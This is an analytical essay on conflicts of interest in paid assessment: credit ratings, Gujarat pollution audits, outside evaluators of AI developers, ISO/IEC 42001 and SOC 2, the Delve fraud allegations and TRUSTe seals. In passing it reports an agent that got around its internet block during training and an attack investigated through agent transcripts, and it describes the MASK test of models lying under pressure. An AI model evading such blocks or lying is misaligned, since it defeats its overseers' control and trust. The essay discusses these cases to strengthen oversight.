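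By the 2000s the agencies earned large fees from rating securities that banks built from mortgages and other debts. John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt divided into safer and riskier layers. A leading agency often gave its top rating, AAA, to a larger share of a bundle than its own main model supported. On average, the AAA layers had only as much protection against losses as the agency's standards required for BBB, three broad grades lower. Bundles whose AAA share exceeded the model's figure by more later suffered worse downgrades.

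There is also some evidence that issuers shopped for ratings. Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found that securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. Issuers may have stopped at one rating because the others were worse, although these securities could also have differed in ways the data did not capture.

Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011). That figure alone is weak evidence that conflicts of interest distorted the ratings, because an agency with no clients to please could also have failed to foresee a nationwide fall in house prices. The change at S&P in 1974 is better evidence, because the bonds were the same and the main difference was who paid.

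### The Gujarat experiment

The most direct test of the client-pays model comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain factories to hire an outside auditor to measure their air and water pollution and report to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected 233 factories for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

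1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
3. Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as a back-check.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

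Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in factory smoke. Back-checks found that 59% actually did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, low enough for a factory to look compliant but not so low as to raise suspicion.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more honestly at the factories the researchers had assigned to them but kept understating pollution at the factories that had hired them, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

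Factories under the new system also polluted less. In a separate survey at the end of the experiment, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other factories. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a typical factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which risked the most from an accurate report because the regulator could close them or cut off their electricity and water.

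Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so their results don't show how much random assignment would have achieved without central payment or back-checks. But they show that changing an assessor's incentives can change what the assessed company does, which is what matters for AI safety.

### What AI assessment could copy

The Gujarat system's back-checks would be easier to apply to AI, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that an assessor tested, while yesterday's smoke cannot be measured again. Suppose a second assessor reruns 50 of the 1,000 questions in a safety test. If the first assessor had misreported one result in ten, the chance that the second would find no misreported results is about 0.5%. If the first had misreported only one in 100, the chance is about 60%, so back-checks this small work best against widespread falsification.

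Back-checks work less well for judgements than for physical measurements. A second engineer can repeat a chimney measurement with the same instrument, but there is no agreed instrument for measuring whether a model would undermine its developer's safeguards. A back-check on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack would have required new investigators to read many of the same transcripts, at a similar cost.

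Random assignment needs enough assessors to choose from. Only about half a dozen companies build the most capable models, and few organisations have the skills to assess them. If four assessors could examine a model for dangerous biological knowledge, but two employed people who had recently worked for its developer, an administrator would have only two to choose from. The developer could probably predict which one it would get, and that assessor would know it was likely to be assigned to the developer again.

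Having few clients also makes an assessor more tempted to soften its findings. An auditor in Gujarat that lost one factory could look for work at hundreds of others. If an AI assessor has five clients that pay it equally and it offends one, it loses a fifth of its income.

The market for assessing deployers looks more like Gujarat's. Britain alone has 524 firms that supply AI assurance, and the banks, hospitals and retailers that use AI far outnumber the developers. There are enough assessors and chatbots for an administrator to assign assessors at random.

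But accurate reports in Gujarat went to a regulator that could punish factories. If an assessor reports a dangerous model only to the company that built it, the company has less reason to change anything. It could still face some pressure if it expects to publish the report or if customers refuse to buy without one.

### The evaluators' letter and AEF-1

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. They included Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and the chief executives of Transluce and Vals AI, which would benefit from more demand for evaluation. The letter sets out five minimum conditions:

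- **Independence.** Developers should not own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them, and payment should never depend on the findings. Evaluators should control what they write and disclose their conflicts.
- **Several viewpoints.** Each developer should embed more than one organisation and let evaluators explain where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
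- **Transparency.** Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject to a time-limited process for removing sensitive material.
- **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues if their conclusions are unflattering.
- **Access.** Evaluators should see what a developer's own senior risk assessors see, and speak privately with relevant staff.

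The conditions on independence and retaliation would reduce softening. Requiring several evaluators, all free to publish, would make shopping harder, because the public would see all five scores instead of only the highest. But the letter would still allow a developer to choose its evaluators and pay them a fixed fee, so a developer could follow every condition and pick the five organisations it expected to be most sympathetic.

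The signatories give AEF-1, a standard from the same forum, as an example of how to put such conditions in writing. It sets minimum terms for outside assessments and has assessors disclose the terms they worked under. METR, Transluce and SecureBio adopted it early.

Earlier reports disclosed very little about how developers selected and paid their evaluators. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to 2025, giving 2 points for a full account of this, 1 for a minimal account and 0 for none. The average was 0.15. Three reports, all by developers about their own models, scored 1. The rest scored 0, including those from METR, Apollo Research and the British government's AI safety institute.

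Readers who know that a developer paid for a report can treat it with more caution, but people tend not to be cautious enough. In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, 2005), participants estimated the value of a jar of coins with advice from people who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the participants' estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the participants did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

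Disclosure inside a report also does nothing about unfavourable reports that never appear, however closely the published one follows the standard.

### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Anthropic announced on the day of the letter that it had agreed to pay Accenture for evaluations. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding such work, and says the company would prefer pooled or government money in the long term.

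Accenture has a lot of other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude, its AI model. It said the two companies had also agreed to invest together in a centre inside Accenture that would design AI products for particular industries. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

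This relationship does not appear to meet the letter's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer. If Accenture's evaluators reported a serious fault in Claude, their colleagues who advise clients to install it could lose sales. Accenture has this interest in the result even though Faculty, its specialist AI business, will lead the evaluation.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independence more narrowly, ruling out evaluators that own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could plausibly count as financially independent. Even if it received all of the $1bn that Anthropic expects to invest over five years, that would average $200m a year, or about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70bn. Accenture is large enough to absorb the loss of one evaluation contract, but it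 could still lose business if its clients stopped trusting Claude.

Accountancy has had the same problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25m for auditing and $27m for other services. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred American auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule for AI that would bar assessors from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate.

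The agreement is not exclusive on either side, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. If Accenture also evaluates other developers, it will depend less on any one of them. But it will also sell services built on the models of companies it evaluates, unless it keeps its evaluation clients separate from its commercial partners.

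### METR's ties

Critics also doubt that METR is independent of Anthropic. The Straits Times reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has pointed to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. According to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026), METR's founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and other staff came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

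In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the rules for accountants, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

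Another criticism concerns METR's donors. Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, alleged that organisations supporting METR are funded partly by Anthropic shares that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave to charity. Protos repeated the allegation in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* but said it had not verified the claim. Moskovitz said the shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him no personal benefit. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of the organisations Bass named, wrote that it had not received the shares.

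METR replies that it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, and Infobae reports that the policy also covers employees of the companies METR evaluates. This answers the accusation that Anthropic pays METR, but not the concerns about friendships, former employers or donors with shares in Anthropic.

METR's published work is better evidence of its independence than its funding policy is. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from AI automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic gave METR much greater access that October, so METR did not lose its place over the criticism. One unfavourable review cannot show that METR never softens a finding, but it counts against the claim that METR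 simply approves whatever Anthropic writes.

Anthropic's influence over what readers can check is easier to document. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and state which redactions mattered, but readers who doubt its independence cannot check its reasoning against the missing evidence.

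Gyges's point about authority applies to any assessor that a developer invites. Developers choose who carries out the reviews, and experts have called this a threat to independence, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Donations can replace a developer's money, but only a law or a binding agreement can take away the developer's power to choose its assessor.

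### Which remedy cures which fault

Proposals to reform the client-pays model often combine several measures that work in different ways.

| Remedy | Effect on softening | Effect on shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy, with the company still choosing its assessor | Small, because the company can take its business elsewhere | None |
| Public funding, with the company still choosing | Small, for the same reason | None |
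| An outside body assigns the assessor | Large, because pleasing the company wins no repeat business | Large, if the company has to publish the assigned result |
| Limit on the share of income from one client | Moderate | None |
| Cooling-off period before changing sides | Moderate, where assessors hope for a job | None |
| Back-checks by a second assessor | Large, if they are frequent enough | None |
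| Publication of every assessment | Small | Large |

A levy changes who pays the assessor, but it has little effect unless it also changes who chooses the assessor. Kalkar and colleagues propose a law that would change both. Companies would pay into a fund, with fees based on how much work their systems require, and a separately governed administrator would select and pay the assessors. A company could object to an assessor that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right expertise, but it could not choose the replacement.

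Assessors would be paid in stages, for example when they finished collecting data and when they delivered the final report. They would earn no bonus for a favourable result, or for finding more faults, since that might tempt them to exaggerate. The fund would keep a reserve for repeat tests, much like Gujarat's back-checks, and neither the companies nor the original assessor could veto these tests.

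One model for the fund is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the work of American auditors and funds the inspections with a compulsory fee on public companies. Each company still hires and pays its own auditor, so American accounting has kept the client-pays model and added something close to back-checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, along with standard contract terms that would prevent companies from shopping for a favourable assessor.

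A voluntary fund is easier to set up but less secure. Meta put $130m into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove posts. The trust holds the board members' contracts, so Meta cannot dismiss a member over one decision. But the board still relies on Meta to add money to the trust, and a developer that disliked its assessors' reports could stop paying into a similar fund.

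Governments could pay the assessors instead. METR estimates that a thorough investigation would cost $10m, so ten a year would cost $100m, a small amount for a large government. Developers would no longer control the assessor's income, but a government that wants its domestic AI companies to succeed may itself pressure the assessor. The government would also have to renew the budget every year.

Assigning the assessor is the only measure in the table that deals with both faults, and companies have resisted it before. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities. The final law only required a study of the idea, and issuers still choose their agencies. Britain's FCA already has a limited version of this power. It can order an independent review of a bank and appoint the reviewer itself, at the bank's expense.

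Limits on the share of fees an assessor can earn from one client would work poorly for AI. The international ethics code for accountants treats a client that provides more than 15% of an audit firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. An assessor would need at least seven equal clients to stay below that limit, and there are fewer than seven leading developers. A specialist assessor could meet it only by finding other work. A strict limit could therefore favour large consultancies such as Accenture, which would meet it easily but whose other business with developers creates a different conflict.

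Cooling-off periods have a similar drawback. Brundage and colleagues want them for people who move in either direction between AI companies and assessors. A two-year period would give an engineer at METR less reason to soften a report about OpenAI in the hope of a job there. But it would also prevent a former OpenAI engineer, who knows where to look for problems, from assessing OpenAI's models until much of that knowledge was out of date.

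A public register of assessment contracts would be a cheaper remedy for developers shopping for a favourable assessor. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial before it enrols its first patient, to stop drug companies from publishing only their successful trials. Assessors could similarly list each contract when they sign it, with the developer's name, the model and a due date for the report. If a developer hired five assessors and published only one report, the register would then show the other four as overdue.

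## What a compliance certificate checks and what it misses

Companies usually hire an outside assessor because someone else wants to see the result. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, charities and universities, published *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* in March 2026. The paper attributes demand to regulation, legal liability and market expectations. A company that faces none of these has little reason to pay for an assessment.

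Demand for AI assurance is currently low. Partnership on AI's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* attributes this to unclear regulatory expectations and limited awareness, not to deployers being indifferent to risk. The organisation expects demand to grow as assessors improve, but assessors need paying clients to improve, so clients and assessors may each wait for the other.

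Companies ask least often for monitoring after deployment, which Partnership on AI considers a basic part of any credible assurance. One likely reason is that monitoring is hard to show to a customer, who would have to read six months of data instead of looking at a certificate on a web page.

### The quickest certificate wins

In June 2026 Scytale, which sells compliance services, put up billboards and drove a truck with an LED screen around New York during Tech Week. Its message to start-ups was that a prospective customer had just asked for SOC 2, a report on security controls, and they didn't have it (Constantin, 2026, *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing*). The campaign appealed to the fear of losing a sale rather than the fear of a security breach.

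Suppose a chatbot vendor has a contract that will earn it £20,000 a month in profit, starting once it gives the customer a certificate (all figures here are invented). A thorough audit costs £60,000 and takes six months, while a quick one costs £8,000 and takes one month. If the customer checks only that the certificate exists, the thorough audit costs the vendor an extra £52,000 in fees and £100,000 in delayed profit. The vendor would choose the thorough audit only if it expected at least £152,000 in return, perhaps from avoiding accidents or from other customers who read the report.

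Thorough assessors then lose clients to quick ones, which is another case of adverse selection. The Journal of Accountancy's *Code of Professional Conduct* page warns American accountants that promises of speed and simplicity are already affecting the market for reports like SOC 2. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, the accounting commentator Blake Oliver complains that the report has become a "checkbox exercise".

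Customers can have their own reasons not to read a supplier's compliance report closely. Clarence Chio, whose company Coverbase sells software for vetting suppliers, describes procurement teams that demand the report, relax once they have it and move on. An employee who collects the report can point to it if the supplier later fails. If she reads all 80 pages and finds a problem, she delays a purchase that her colleagues want.

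### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines by which a company decides how to build or use AI. Both developers and deployers can obtain a certificate. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had one.

The company first decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover. It assesses the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people, then works through a list of 38 controls, such as keeping event logs and documenting where data came from. It can leave out a control if it explains why in a document called a statement of applicability.

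ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. A company seeking a certificate hires a certification body, usually a private firm, and a national accreditation body may have checked that firm's competence. The auditors first read the company's documents to see whether its management system is ready for a full audit. They then interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the documents. If company policy requires a manager to approve each new model, the auditors might pick five releases and ask to see the approvals.

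The company has to correct any major failure before it gets the certificate, which lasts three years. Auditors return each year for a shorter check.

The standard sets no minimum level of safety for a model. Under one control, the company defines how it will test its AI and which results it will accept. An auditor can confirm that the company set a pass mark of, say, 95% and that its AI reached it, but the company largely decides how hard the test is and whether 95% is safe enough.

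### SOC 2

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) created SOC 2, which is an accountant's report, not a certificate, though companies often advertise it as one. It belongs to a family of reports that, according to AICPA's *System and Organization Controls*, help customers assess the risks of outsourcing a service. Every SOC 2 report covers security. A company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy or "processing integrity", which is whether a system processes data completely and accurately.

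The company describes its system and lists its controls, and a licensed accounting firm examines them. In a type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. In a type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

Most of these tests use samples. From several thousand changes to a company's software, an auditor might pick 25 and check that a second engineer approved each one. If the company skipped approval for 10% of changes, the sample would have a 93% chance of including at least one unapproved change. If it skipped approval for 2%, the chance would be 40%.

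The auditor then gives an opinion. An unqualified opinion means the controls met the criteria, a qualified opinion means they met the criteria except for stated problems, and an adverse opinion means they did not. The report also lists the tests and any exceptions the auditor found. A company with an adverse opinion can truthfully tell a customer that it has a SOC 2 report, so the customer has to read the opinion to learn whether the controls met the criteria.

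The security criteria cover the protection of a chatbot's data and the computers it runs on. If a thief copied customers' conversations through a former employee's account that nobody had closed, an auditor would treat the open account as a failed control. A report limited to security would not cover harmful advice that the chatbot gave those customers over a well-protected connection.

### A pharmacy chatbot that passes every check

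Suppose a company sells a chatbot to pharmacies. It has an AI policy, training records for every employee, and a risk register that lists "harmful medical advice" and names the manager responsible. It tests each new model on 500 questions about medicines, and the current model scored 98% against a pass mark of 95%.

The chatbot has a fault that appears only in long conversations. If a customer mentions taking warfarin, a blood thinner, and ten messages later asks what to take for back pain, the chatbot recommends ibuprofen 30% of the time. Taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding.

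| Check | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, policy and training | Signed policy; training record for each employee | Pass |
| ISO/IEC 42001, risk assessment | Register with harmful advice listed and a manager responsible | Pass |
| ISO/IEC 42001, testing | Test plan; score of 98% against a pass mark of 95% | Pass |
| SOC 2, access to systems | Sample of accounts belonging to former staff | Pass |
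| SOC 2, software changes | Sample of 25 approvals | Pass |
| Test of the chatbot in long conversations | Ten conversations that mention warfarin early and pain later | 97% chance of exposing the fault |

The records in this example are genuine and the auditors are honest. A pharmacist could write the ten conversations in an afternoon. An ISO auditor who knew enough about medicine might have asked why the company tested only single questions, but could have issued the certificate without asking.

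Reading a random sample of real conversations would work less well. If one conversation in 1,000 involved warfarin and a later question about pain, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would have about a 26% chance of including the dangerous advice. The test in the last row works because someone who knows which medicines are dangerous to combine chose the questions.

The *AI Assurance Report* template from the Data Science for Social Good project has assessors give one opinion on how a company builds and monitors its system and another on whether the system's outputs meet its goals. The pharmacy company could then get a good opinion on its procedures and a bad one on its chatbot, and customers would see both. Some newer standards, including AIUC-1, also require tests of the AI itself.

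### Gaps between the documents and the chatbot

The company chooses what to submit for assessment. A company with ten AI products could get a certificate for the one that summarises its internal meetings, then display the badge on a website that sells its chatbot. The certificate states its scope, but a customer who sees only the badge won't know which product it covers.

SOC 2 also lets a company leave a supplier's controls out of the report, which is called carving out. A vendor that rents its language model can carve out the model's developer, so the report covers the vendor's website and staff accounts but not the developer's controls, even though the developer's model writes the advice. Partnership on AI recommends that policy prioritize assurance of the whole system, which here means the model together with the vendor's instructions, filters and data.

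Audit evidence can become outdated as the AI system changes. If a SOC 2 report covers January to June and a customer reads it the following June, its newest evidence is a year old. A company that replaces its model every four months will use nine models during the three years of an ISO certificate. Its auditors will make an initial assessment and two yearly checks before the renewal audit, so most of those models could be introduced and replaced between visits. The company should have its own procedure for approving updates, and the auditors can review past approvals, but only after customers have started using the new model.

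A control can also be in place but not work. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot has a filter for dangerous advice. An auditor who reads the settings can confirm that the filter is on. If the auditor instead runs 100 dangerous replies through the filter and 40 get through, the company learns that it needs a better one.

Human responses to alarms need testing too. OpenAI's monitor flagged the agent that got around its internet block in September 2026, but the company was slow to stop the training run. Checking a written procedure would not have revealed that delay, but an unannounced drill that timed the response might have.

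A legal commentary on Mondaq advises customers to ask which systems a SOC 2 report covers, when the testing took place, what has changed since and how independent the auditor was. These are good questions, but the pharmacy company could answer them all satisfactorily and its customers would still need to ask how the chatbot performed in conversations like theirs.

### Safety tests that measure general ability

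Testing the model directly doesn't help if the test measures something other than safety. Richard Ren and colleagues examined this problem in *Safetywashing* (2024) by comparing dozens of language models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

The researchers first combined each model's results on tests of general ability, such as knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, into a single capability score. They chose the weights using a statistical method called principal component analysis, so that the score captured as much of the difference between models as possible. They then calculated how closely results on each safety benchmark correlated with the capability score and with the amount of computing used in training.

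Many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with both, including a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions and a test of moral judgement. Tests of social bias had a much weaker link to ability. More capable models did worse on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, where knowing less counts as safer.

Ren and colleagues call presenting a gain in ability as a gain in safety "safetywashing". Suppose a vendor's new model scores 80 on a safety benchmark and its old one scored 60. If other models of the same general ability as the new one average 78, only 2 of the 20 points could come from the vendor's safety work. The vendor would probably have gained the other 18 by renting any newer model.

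Those 18 points can still be useful to customers. A more capable model may remember the warfarin ten messages later, which helps the patient whether or not the improvement came from safety training. But a model can gain the same points and remain just as likely to deceive its users or help someone build a weapon, so buyers shouldn't rely on the score to rule out such behaviour.

The results describe models available by 2024, and the correlations may differ for current ones. Later work has tried to build tests that separate the two qualities. MASK, a benchmark Ren and others released in 2025, first uses a neutral question to find out what a model believes, then pressures it to say something else. A model counts as lying if it contradicts its earlier answer, but not if it gives the same wrong answer both times. More capable models gave more accurate answers to the neutral questions, but they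 were not more honest under pressure.

### The accusations against Delve

Delve, an American start-up, promised to use AI to get companies through SOC 2 and similar audits in days. Its founders, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, left MIT in 2023 to build it, and it soon reached a valuation of $300m, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Much of its business was ordinary data security, but its customers included AI companies, and the fraud accusation concerns the kind of report those companies show to buyers.

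In March 2026 a former client of Delve, writing as DeepDelver, accused the company of faking compliance. The accusation, made in *Delve*, drew on several clients' experiences and on a spreadsheet and audit reports that had leaked the previous December. The most serious allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' test procedures and conclusions before any independent review, and that the auditors then signed them. DeepDelver also alleged that almost all of Delve's clients in the previous six months had used the same two audit firms.

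According to Blasting News' *Delve sotto accusa per 'fake compliance'* (2026), 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports allegedly used nearly identical text, with only the logo, signature and client's name changed. DeepDelver describes ready-made minutes for board meetings that never happened and a list of ten standard risks for every client to adopt. Delve's software also allegedly let a client publish a page of security measures before doing any work. The page for DeepDelver's company listed a data recovery rehearsal and a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, but DeepDelver says the company had done neither.

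DeepDelver's account of the sale fits buyers' incentive to choose the quickest and cheapest certificate. Delve first asked for $15,000, then $13,000, then $6,000 after the client mentioned a competitor. For that price it offered SOC 2, a second security certificate and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the test, that would have been $30 an hour, far too little to pay a skilled tester in the United States. DeepDelver admits noticing warning signs but wanting "to get the job done quickly and move on".

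Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company issues audit reports or fakes evidence. Delve says licensed auditors test the controls independently and issue the final reports, and that customers can choose their own auditor. It describes the board minutes and policies as templates for customers to correct, and says reports share language because companies adopt the same standard controls.

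The similarity of the reports is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Two companies that both require passwords and encrypt their laptops may well have identical descriptions of those controls. Identical findings would be harder to explain, because some companies skip an approval or forget to close an account. DeepDelver writes that Delve told clients none of its audits had ever failed. If one honest audit in 100 failed, the chance of 500 passing in a row would be less than 1%. Delve could reply that few of its clients would fail because it prepares them thoroughly before the auditor arrives.

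The timing of the conclusions matters more. Delve itself says that customers edit a draft report before the auditors independently test the controls. That is acceptable if the draft only describes the customer's system, since the customer is responsible for that description. If the draft already contains the auditor's findings, the audit is worthless. The dated drafts and the auditors' working papers could show whether the findings were written before the testing.

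In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik apologised to customers for the inconvenience and wrote that Delve "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve removed some audit firms from its network, stopped automation that interacted with audits, and offered free new audits and penetration tests. Kaushik also said that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen data and used it in a smear campaign that included fabricated claims. The theft, if it happened, would not show whether the stolen reports were genuine audits. The remedies do not prove the allegations either, since a company that had only chosen careless auditors might offer the same ones.

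Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, which Kocalar described as "parting ways". Customers including Lovable and Wispr Flow announced that they were moving to competitors, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. None of these business decisions depended on a finding of fraud.

The AICPA says it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor. Its description fits Delve, but it hasn't named the company or reported any finding, and the allegations of fraud remain unproven. The AICPA says it will act against members who failed to follow professional standards, and it can refer unlicensed auditors to state regulators.

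Scape, a Delve customer, told its own clients that its security controls existed and worked independently of Delve. In *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026), Scape says the open question is whether anyone had properly verified them. Scape may be right about its security, but clients can't use an unreliable report to tell a careful company from a careless one, so the careful company loses most of what it paid for.

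The case also raises a conflict of interest beyond those in the client-pays model. If a software platform sends an audit firm hundreds of clients, the firm has more to lose by annoying the platform than any one client. Boulay's *Delve Allegations Raise Concerns for Automated Compliance* argues that platforms should not choose the auditor. Boulay is an accounting firm that competes for this work, but the advice is sound.

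Customers may read reports more carefully if flawed ones could cost them money. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that liability for flawed certificates may fall on the companies that relied on them. A pharmacy that expected to share the cost of a customer's injury would have good reason to ask for the warfarin test before buying the chatbot.

### What good records can do

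Paperwork can still be useful. Naming a manager in a risk register gives that person a reason to act, because colleagues will know whom to ask if something goes wrong. This may be the first real safety measure in a company where everyone assumes someone else checks the chatbot.

Preparing the documents can also reveal that a control is missing. To complete the emergency section, the pharmacy company must name who can switch off the chatbot on a Sunday. If nobody can, the company can fix that before a customer is hurt, even if the auditor never reads the page.

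Records matter most after an accident. Suppose a customer goes to hospital after a company's chatbot advises taking ibuprofen with warfarin. With logs of conversations and model versions, the company can find and warn other customers who received the same advice. It can also see which update introduced the fault, and that its 500 test questions never included a long conversation. Without the logs, it may learn no more until another customer is hurt. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack also depended on the transcripts and messages the agents left behind.

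Another argument for certificates is that they cost less than investigations. A village pharmacy cannot commission an investigation like METR's and may only be able to afford a check of a supplier's documents. Even a false document can be useful later, because whoever signed it has made a specific claim that others can disprove. If a company's records describe a board meeting on 3 March, an investigator can ask the directors where they were that day.

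## Whether certified companies behave more safely

A company can earn its certificate honestly and still have as many accidents as a company without one. Comparing accident rates between certified and uncertified companies may not show whether certificates help, because companies usually choose whether to seek one, and the two groups may have differed from the start.

Certified companies may be more or less safe than uncertified ones. A careful company already meets most of the requirements, so a certificate costs it little, but a careless company may need one more because customers distrust it. Researchers call both of these selection effects because they result from which companies apply. A treatment effect is a change that certification itself causes, such as a company fixing a fault before the auditor arrives.

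### Separating selection from change

To tell the two apart, researchers need to know how companies behaved before certification. The table gives invented figures for two groups of chatbot vendors, in dangerous answers per 10,000 conversations.

| Group | Year before certification | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors that got certificates | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Vendors that did not | 10 | 9 | −1 |

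Certification can explain only about 1 point of the 5-point gap in dangerous answers between certified and uncertified chatbots in the second year. The other 4 points existed before any vendor had a certificate. Certified vendors then improved by 2 points and the others by 1. The certifier could still truthfully advertise that certified chatbots gave 56% fewer dangerous answers in the second year.

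This method, called difference in differences, assumes that the two groups would have improved equally without certification, which may not be true. If a vendor hires a safety manager who repairs the chatbot and also applies for a certificate, the method would wrongly attribute the effect of the repairs to certification. A vendor might also apply after an unusually bad year, and its record would probably have improved anyway.

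Random assignment deals with both problems, as it did in the Gujarat experiment on pollution audits. A certifier with more applicants than it can handle might choose by lottery which companies to assess first, then compare the two groups while the second waits.

If careful vendors are more likely to have certificates, a bank can use certificates to pick a safer chatbot, even if certification changed nothing at the vendor. A government deciding whether to make certificates compulsory needs to know whether certification itself makes vendors safer, because certificates can't help customers identify careful vendors once every vendor has to have one.

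### TRUSTe's privacy seals

TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without a seal among roughly half a million of the most popular websites.

The safety ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company that had Edelman on its advisory board. Its software gave a different email address to every sign-up form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also used virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware. Edelman made the same comparison for BBBOnLine, a competing seal.

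| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. About one in 264 untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with one in 590 trustworthy sites, so a well-informed visitor would have treated the seal as a mild warning. The difference remained after Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type. It was smaller, but still present, among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

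A site could keep its promises to TRUSTe and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests, because the tests did not match TRUSTe's rules. For example, TRUSTe set no limit on email, and registering at one certified site, which offered free gifts, brought 485 emails a week. Edelman defends using the tests by arguing that visitors took the seal as a sign of good business practice in general.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding when an earlier version of Edelman's paper appeared. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had first had to change its policies, practices or website. Both sides could be right. If 8% of the applicants' sites had been untrustworthy and TRUSTe's demands cut that to 5.4%, certification would have improved those sites, but they could still be less trustworthy than sites without the seal. Edelman compared sites with and without the seal,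 which is what a visitor needed to know, but this comparison cannot show how the certified sites would have behaved without certification.

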